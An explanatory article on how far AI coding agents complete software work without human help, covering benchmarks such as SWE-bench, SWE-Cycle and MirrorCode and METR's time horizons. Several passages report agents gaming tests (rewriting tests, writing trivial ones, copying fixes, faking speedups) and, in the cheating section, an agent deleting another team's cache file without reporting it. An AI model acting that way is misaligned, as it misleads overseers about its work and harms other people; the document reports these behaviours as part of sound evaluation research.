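# Can AI systems complete engineering tasks on their own, or only together with people?

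## Solving, completing and completing without supervision

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs the program, and uses the result to choose its next step. Companies sell these agents to programmers, and researchers test them on tasks ranging from one-line fixes to whole compilers. Whether an agent can finish engineering work on its own is a harder question than whether it can write correct code, because the work isn't finished until someone can use the result. People often do a lot to get it that far, such as writing the instructions, setting up the machine, discarding bad versions and fixing the good one.

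A task is *solvable* for an AI agent if at least some attempts succeed, whatever help people gave. Suppose a user reports that a backup program sometimes truncates the last file in an archive. A developer gives the report to an agent five times, each time with a fresh copy of the code, and only one of the five patches fixes the bug. The bug is solvable for this agent, but the program still truncates files. The developer then reads all five patches, picks the one that works, removes a needless change to the logging code and adds a test. The developer and the agent have now *completed* the task together. *Autonomous completion* means that an agent produces a result good enough to use, with no human step between the initial brief and acceptance. For example, an agent receives the same report once, reproduces the bug, writes and tests a fix and submits it, and the project accepts it unchanged.

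Most projects receive such work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that its author submits for review. A maintainer decides whether to accept the change and is responsible for it afterwards, so a person usually makes that decision even when an agent completed the work autonomously. A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it without further work. If the maintainer asks for a different kind of lock around the archive and the agent makes the change, the completion no longer counts as autonomous, because a person corrected the work even though the agent wrote every line.

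*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, feedback and a rule for when to stop. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, the model requests a test run, and the harness checks the request against its policy and passes it on. The operating system then runs the tests, and the output becomes the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

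A verifier is a test suite or other automatic check used to determine whether a result counts as correct. Developers can let the agent use it to correct its work along the way, or hold it back for a final grade. An agent that satisfies the verifier without doing the task behind it is cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking. In the backup example, an agent could rewrite the test to accept a short file, so the test would pass while users went on losing data.

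### Where people contribute

Human input is anything a person adds to the work. It can enter at nine points.

| Human input | In the backup example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Stating that archives must be complete and that old ones must stay readable |
| Environment | Installing the compiler and libraries that the program needs |
| Tests | Writing a check that compares each restored file with the original |
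| Hints | Mentioning that the fault appears only when two backups run at once |
| Correction midway | Stopping the agent when it starts to redesign the archive format |
| Choice among attempts | Picking the one patch in five that works |
| Review | Reading the patch and judging whether it removes the cause |
| Repair | Taking out the needless change to the logging code |
| Responsibility | Answering to the user who loses a file next year |

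The word "autonomous" usually means that some of these are absent and the rest remain. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 changes to large codebases, and nobody helped an agent during a run. But before the run, an engineer who knew the codebase had written the request (median length 148 words), set up an environment with the dependencies installed, and built a grader to reject changes that a maintainer would refuse to merge.

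*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that preparation helps. It split each of 489 real software issues into setting up the environment, writing the fix and writing tests for it. When the other parts were supplied, the best of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fully solved 78% of the set-up tasks, 40% of the fixes and 67% of the test-writing tasks. When an agent had to do all three from a bare repository, each model fully solved less than 14% of the issues. Some drop was certain because the agent had to succeed at all three tasks, but multiplying Sonnet's separate rates gives 21%, and it reached only 12%. Guan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to agents writing trivial tests that their own code would pass. The scoring was strict, since a solution needed full marks both when its code was read and when it was run. Newer models have since overtaken the six.

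"Supervised" has just as broad a meaning. It applies both to a programmer who watches every command for an afternoon and to one who glances at a finished patch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user: an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for guidance, an approver who signs off, and an observer. Other scales, recorded in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), are based on the agent's task performance or its own role instead, so two products at "level 3" on different scales may have little in common.

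Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they distinguish it from capability. A weak agent on a simple, well-defined job may therefore have more autonomy than a strong agent that must ask before each action. Autonomous completion, by contrast, is an outcome, and an agent can run unattended to the end without completing the task. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives an example from 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in all of its trials, but an outside check found that it had resolved 44% of them.

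Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an essay on the missing role of people in coding-agent research, that full autonomy and constant supervision are not the only options. They want agents to pause at decisions that will shape the rest of the work and let the user make them. Tests are the usual substitute for supervision, but they argue that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence and the user has to check both.

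### Several attempts at one task

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. At p = 0.5 and k = 5, it is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

With five attempts, an agent that fails half the time will almost always produce at least one good patch, but someone has to recognise it. A developer who picks one of the five at random is back at a 50% success rate. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes coverage (at least one of the answers is right) from identifiability (there is information with which to find it). Repeated sampling provides only coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage on mathematics problems eventually rose past 95%, while majority voting and selection by a scoring model levelled off before 100 samples.

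A flawed verifier recovers some of the difference. If a test suite accepts every correct patch and 20% of wrong ones, a developer who picks at random among the passing patches has about an 82% chance of getting a correct one, compared with 97% if the developer could always recognize a correct patch. The same suite does worse on hard tasks. With a success rate of 10%, at least one of five attempts is correct 41% of the time, but the developer ends up with a correct patch only 29% of the time, because most of the passing patches are wrong.

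The formula also needs the success rate for the individual task, not an average over many tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in five tries on about 79 of the 100 tasks, and all five times on fewer than one. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that it succeeded at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9. The model could solve some tasks nearly every time and many others not at all, so extra attempts helped much less than the average suggests. Even for a single task, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which is to calculate the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, this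 gives 78% for k = 5, while the simple formula gives 67%.

For unsupervised work, the more informative measure is how often every attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 23.4% of its ExpertCrowd-SWE runs, slightly less than Claude Opus 5.5, and solved fewer tasks at least once (36), yet it solved 15 tasks on all five runs. A team that can check several patches would do better with Opus, while a team that will use the first patch it gets has reason to prefer Astra. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, uses success in at least one of three trials to measure capability and success in all three to measure reliability, and reports that scores are two to three times lower on the second measure.

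### Many steps in one task

A long task can easily fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If a task needs N steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, the chance of success is pᴺ. Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, the chance drops below one half at the 69th step.

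Repairing errors changes the result more than small gains in accuracy do. If an agent catches and fixes four of every five errors in the ten-step task, the effective failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1% and the chance of success rises to 90%. Wang, Wen and colleagues also model errors that don't cause failure immediately. In their example, an error arises at 3% of steps, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each later step. Over 100 steps, about one run in ten avoids a fatal error if the agent never recovers, and about six in ten do if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. A person who checks the work midway and spots an error also raises the recovery rate.

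Evidence on whether real agents follow the simple formula is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted early-2025 agents about as well as a more complicated curve. The data came from work on time horizons, the task lengths at which AIs are likely to succeed half the time. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents of that time recovered poorly from mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a steeper decline than independent steps would produce and suggests that agents persist in an error once they have made it, although average success in its data did not fall between long tasks (50.5%)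 and very long ones (52.1%).

By contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 did better on chains of requests to web services than the chained-step formula predicts. The model passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of twenty, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate subtask, and some probably arises because a model that can handle the start of a chain tends to handle the rest. The formula is best used as a baseline, because it cannot predict an agent's success on a given task without a measurement of how often that agent catches its own errors.

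In one study of failed runs, AI agents usually did not act on evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on general question-answering tasks rather than software. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excluded successful runs, in which agents may have caught many mistakes.

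### Why systems programming is an informative test

Systems programming means writing software that other software runs on. In this field, the word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings. An operating-system kernel, such as Linux, is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor.

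Much of this work gives clear, objective feedback. Automated tests can check whether source code compiles, whether a patched operating-system kernel boots in a virtual machine, and whether a GPU kernel returns the right numbers within some tolerance, as well as how fast it runs. Agents have built a C compiler, which can be tested by compiling existing programs and checking that they run properly. A harness can return such results to the model hundreds of times without human attention. If agents can complete demanding work alone anywhere, they should be able to do it here, where a strong verifier is available throughout.

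The feedback in this same field misses some faults. The backup program truncates a file only when two processes reach the archive in a particular order. If that happens once in a thousand runs, a hundred test runs will all pass about 90% of the time, even if the patch changes nothing. Hardware causes a similar problem. A driver may work on the tester's machine but fail on a revision of the chip that the tester does not own, and a GPU kernel tuned for one processor may be slow on another. Mistakes can also do serious damage. An operating-system kernel has full control of memory, so an error there can crash the whole machine or expose the data of every program on it.

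AI systems almost entirely fail to account for long-term upkeep. A plausible patch is a code change that stops the reported crash, whether or not it is the right fix. For example, an agent might add a check that skips a write whenever a pointer is empty. The crash disappears and every test passes, but the cause of the empty pointer remains in the code for a maintainer to find years later.

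## Benchmarks graded by automatic tests

Much of the evidence on what coding agents can do alone comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The agent works on each task without human help, and a program then grades the result by running tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for many later coding benchmarks. Each of its tasks pairs a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that fixed the problem.

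### One run from start to finish

One SWE-bench task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. A user complained that pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, ignored type hints, which are annotations that state what kind of value a variable holds. A developer fixed this, and the benchmark's makers later turned it into a task, using the code as it stood before the fix and setting aside the project's tests for grading.

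Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a procedure in which the research group first starts a container, an isolated Linux environment with the project's libraries already installed. The group cuts off network access and deletes all version history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix. The model receives the issue text, the code, tools for running commands and editing files, and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The prompt also includes an instruction not to modify the tests. After each action, the harness shows the model its remaining budget, and the run ends when the model submits its changes or exceeds that budget.

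OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that grading uses two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes before and after the fix and is meant to catch damage to other parts of the code. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

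In the pylint task, an agent can make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the human developer created but that does not appear in the issue. If an agent picks another name or doesn't write a separate function, the test file crashes on import.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of model announcements. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

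They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the task description. For example, a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests cover all three bugs that the original change fixed.

OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so the percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 59.4% found faulty amount to 82 of the 138 tasks, or 16% of all 500, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to pass, which would put the highest realistic score at about 84%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). That score means it failed 25 tasks,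 so it passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed or memorized some of the unstated requirements.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data included its tasks or answers. SWE-bench is highly exposed to this because its issues and fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about the tasks, adapting its approach over 15 turns, and found strong contamination in each. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix from a fragment of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, output details of the fix, including line numbers.

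Contamination also makes narrow tests easier to pass, because a model that remembers the original fix can match its details. For one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. A model without that knowledge could solve the problem and still fail the tests.

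It is hard to say how much contamination raises scores. OpenAI found contamination rarer and milder in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, than in SWE-bench Verified, and recommended Pro instead. Guan and colleagues found the opposite when they screened both sets for SWE-Cycle. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to write each fix without seeing the issue and discarded every task on which it succeeded, which removed 124 of 731 tasks from Pro and only one of 500 from Verified. The two teams tested different models, and OpenAI checked whether models could recite a fix when questioned, not whether they could write one without seeing the issue, so neither result gives a contamination rate for current models.

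In July 2026, less than five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its endorsement, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings. It found that some models had copied fixes from the projects' version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI deletes this history to prevent such copying. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" as part of a programme of benchmark audits, whose launch was announced in October by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

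Tests can also be too weak. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that gaps in test coverage let through up to 28.4% of incorrect patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would also reject many changes that pass the tests.

When tests fail some correct solutions and pass some wrong ones, the errors partly cancel out in a model's score, but they reduce the differences between models. If a model's work is correct on a share t of tasks, and the tests fail a share a of correct solutions and pass a share b of wrong ones, its score is t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b. If a is 10% and b is 28%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 65%, and one right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 19 in the scores.

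The leading models scored close together on SWE-bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in May 2026, separates them much further. It has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source repositories, and people wrote both the problems and the tests from scratch instead of taking them from past fixes. The requests are short, many different solutions are acceptable, and a solution takes about 5.5 times as much code as in SWE-bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that in June 2026 GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 5%. Better tests and harder tasks may each explain part of the wider spread.

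Newer models show a similar pattern on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote its grading criteria, and a solution that misses an essential one scores zero. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, which had been within about seven points of the leader, dropped to 28.6% and 26.3%.

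### What people supply before a run

Even when the tests are sound, people have prepared the specification, environment and tests that a SWE-bench agent starts with, and reviewers have removed many of the vague requests. The agent can also assume that the code needs changing and that a solution exists, because a developer has already written one. Benchmarks built on Linux kernel crashes work the same way, and their main test is whether the kernel still crashes.

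Passing a benchmark graded by automatic tests shows that an agent can do a specified, checkable job unaided. It cannot show whether the agent would have noticed that the job needed doing or asked about an ambiguous request, and it gives little indication of how easy the new code will be to maintain. Cognition reports from its work on Devin that people have to step in because models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

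On SWE-Cycle, agents had to prepare the environment and write the tests as well as the fix. Having to do this preparation themselves lowered some models' scores more than others'. The table shows the percentage of issues that each model fully solved, and the "Predicted" column is the product of the model's separate success rates on the three tasks.

| Model | Set-up only | Fix only | Tests only | Predicted for all three | Actual for all three |
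|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1 | 40.1 | 67.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0 | 37.8 | 60.5 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 39.7 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66.5 | 28.8 | 46.0 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3 | 34.5 | 52.1 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.4 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The models' success rates were between 22 and 32 percentage points lower when they did the whole job than when they wrote only the fix. For GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7, having to succeed three times explains nearly all of the drop. Kimi-K2.5 did far worse than its success rates on the separate parts predict. The prediction is probably somewhat low for every model, because a project that is easy to set up may also be easy to fix. Combining the parts may therefore have lowered success rates more than the table suggests.

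In the full task, the agents' code worked more often but was less well written. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score for how well its fixes worked when run rose from 57 to 90 out of 100, while its score for code quality, judged by reading the code, fell from 68 to 61. Guan and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents being able to write, run and repair code in a loop, and the fall to the layers of patches this left behind. The grading may also have helped raise the first score, because in the full task the grader ran a fix against the agent's own tests unless those tests were poor. Still, writing tests seemed to help the agents, since their scores for set-up and code fell when the researchers removed test-writing from the full task.

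No fixed script could grade such open-ended work, so the researchers used another AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to read and run the code. It agreed with human annotators in more than 95% of sampled cases. People also settled 371 cases in which the agent and a conventional grading script disagreed, and found the agent right in 98.6% of them. The scripts' mistakes included rejecting valid alternatives (36% of the cases), breaking down (33%) and accepting superficial fixes (27%).

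### Whole programs and long jobs

Most SWE-bench fixes are small. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Several benchmarks from 2026 have agents work on whole programs instead.

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 22 programs from published technical standards, including a parser for the C language, a decoder for ZIP files and a solver for logic problems. Each program needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code, which the researchers equate to weeks or months of work for an experienced developer. The agents had to write in MoonBit, a language so new that they had few similar programs to copy or remember. They received the standards, a task statement, a fixed list of the functions to write and a tenth of the tests. They could submit their work repeatedly and found out each time whether it passed the hidden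 tests.

GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 programs and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Both finished all six easy ones. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate dropped sharply on the eight hard programs, and Claude Opus 4.6 began to fail at medium difficulty. These rates are much higher than those on SWE-Cycle's full task, although the programs are far larger. A likely reason is that a published standard specifies almost everything the program should do, and results from the hidden tests repeatedly showed the agent whether it had finished. SWE-Cycle's grader also marked down poorly written code, while Zhang and colleagues did not score code quality. The difference in models does not explain the gap, since the later GPT-5.4 solved only 11% of the SWE-Cycle issues.

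MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses a finished program as the specification instead of a written standard. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program any number of times but cannot see its source code or use the internet. It also gets the documentation, examples of test inputs and a tool that scores its work against the visible tests. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of these are hidden, so a program can't pass by just storing the answers to the visible tests.

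Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 of computing to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The attempt counted as a failure because the benchmark requires every test to pass, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001, missing one unusual case in a command for editing dates. On another program, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.

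The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed the most complex programs. The developers put the leading models of a year earlier at about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may explain part of it. The current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows seven days per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with the launch figures.

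ProgramBench has a similar design to MirrorCode but gives a very different result. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard collected 200 programs for agents to reproduce, given a working copy of each and its documentation. As of June 2026, no model had passed all the tests for any program. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for six programs, or 3%. The same model scored 56% on MirrorCode, so that score must reflect the choice of tasks and the conditions. ProgramBench's programs range from entr, a small tool that runs a command whenever a file changes, to FFmpeg, a huge audio and video processing system whose documentation covers only a small part of what it does. Budgets may also matter, since Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks allow only $1–10 per task.

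AI agents scored low on longer jobs inside existing code in early 2026. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 20 tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The researchers started from 958 computer science assignments and 50 real workflows. The coding agent Codex could already do most of the assignments, so they kept only hard tasks that they could grade consistently. The low scores therefore do not give a success rate for long jobs in general.

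Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate, 16.7%. The pass rate does not count partial progress, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 50.7% of the required steps. In 38% of its runs, however, it completed less than 30% of them. In about 22% of runs, it also broke something that had previously worked. The researchers read 50 failed runs from several agents and found few simple coding mistakes. More often, an agent kept retrying a plan that could not work, mistook a fault in the environment for a fault in the code, or forgot an earlier constraint.

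The same study measured what different kinds of help are worth to Opus 4.6:

| Help | Pass rate | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results after each attempt, then another try | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| A person's plan before the start | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| A person's plan, plus up to three rounds of guidance on request | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Feng, Sun and colleagues conclude that research should concentrate on collaboration between people and agents, but automatic feedback played a larger role in their results than this suggests. Test results alone provided 38 of the 45 points gained, and with 20 tasks, the remaining 7 points amount to one or two tasks. However, the feedback came from the same tests that decided the grade, and an agent on a new job would not have such tests unless someone wrote them. Preparing each task, including its tests, took the researchers about 40 hours.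 The human plan also produced a slightly higher pass rate in about a third of the time.

Several generations of models have appeared since these tests. Short runs may also explain some of the failures. The unaided agent stopped after 18 minutes on average, while the MirrorCode agents worked for hours or days.

### Cheating

A faulty test affects all agents, but some agents also look for ways around the test. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Rates also differ greatly between Google's models,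 with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This run would have passed a test that measured only free space.

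These rates cannot simply be subtracted from benchmark scores, because the scenarios differ from benchmark tasks and many tricks fail when the grader uses hidden tests. The opportunities to cheat also depend on what the test measures. When the score is a running time, for example, an agent can fake a speedup, as some have done with GPU kernels.

Benchmark designers can block many of these routes. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI copies the finished code into a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent cannot pass by secretly calling it. Epoch AI also compares the outputs somewhere the agent cannot access. When the researchers explicitly told agents to get a high score by cheating, none succeeded. Ordinary projects usually lack this separation, because their tests are in the repository the agent is editing.

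## Measuring autonomy by the length of human tasks

A benchmark score depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, got very different results on MirrorCode and ProgramBench. A score also gives little idea of how large a job someone could hand over to an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead uses human working time as a common scale. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, times skilled people on each task and then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which is called the agent's 50% time horizon.

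### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

From January to November 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives writing a specified function and training a classifier as typical examples.

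METR first measures how long people take to complete the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take two hours and a third takes 16, the task's human time is four hours, whereas an ordinary average would be almost seven. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

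To test an AI agent, METR first tries each new model on a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in a larger test set, within a limit on tokens and time. Nobody helps the agent during a run. Afterwards, staff, AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers read the flagged runs and correct the scores. They also check that the agent had a large enough token budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

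METR then fits a curve for each agent. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The constant α is higher for stronger agents, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The fit picks the values that best match the observed successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that many variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon H satisfies log₂ H = α/β, and the formula becomes

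ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(H / t)

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours, which is about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
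| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

The illustrative slope is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β just under 0.6. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, but even at that length the model fails one time in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

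The 80% horizon also has a weaker basis than the 50% one. With only two constants, the curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. Its extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the predicted success on short tasks even if the agent does as well on them as before. The choice of curve also affects the 80% horizon. Under the constant-risk model that Ord tested, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of just over five hours, not 3.2. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

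### What a horizon measures

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. Running for 19 days did not give the MirrorCode agent a 19-day horizon, because a slow agent can spend any amount of time on a task.

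The people whose completion times METR uses are skilled in their field but new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need for the same work in a familiar job. Suppose the maintainer of the backup program can fix the truncated archive in 20 minutes, while a contractor needs three hours, mostly to learn how the program locks its files. An agent with a three-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of fixing the bug, but success saves the maintainer only 20 minutes, minus the time spent reading the patch.

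An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs on a task were independent and followed the fitted curve. A team that wants to know whether an agent can do a particular two-hour job therefore learns more from trying the agent on that job than from the horizon.

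A series of short tasks does not count as one long task. In METR's example, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The chance of success also differs. The agent in the table has a 77% chance of completing one four-hour task. If its successes are independent, it has a 35% chance of completing all four of a set of four-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a single 16-hour task.

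A time horizon comes closer than pass@k to measuring autonomous completion, because it counts every run rather than only the best of several. But like a benchmark score, it leaves out the preparation people do before a run and the maintainer's decision afterwards about whether to accept the result.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly where a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

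The revision changed the results for individual models considerably. The table shows 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
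| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the earliest models and reused their old results. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks.

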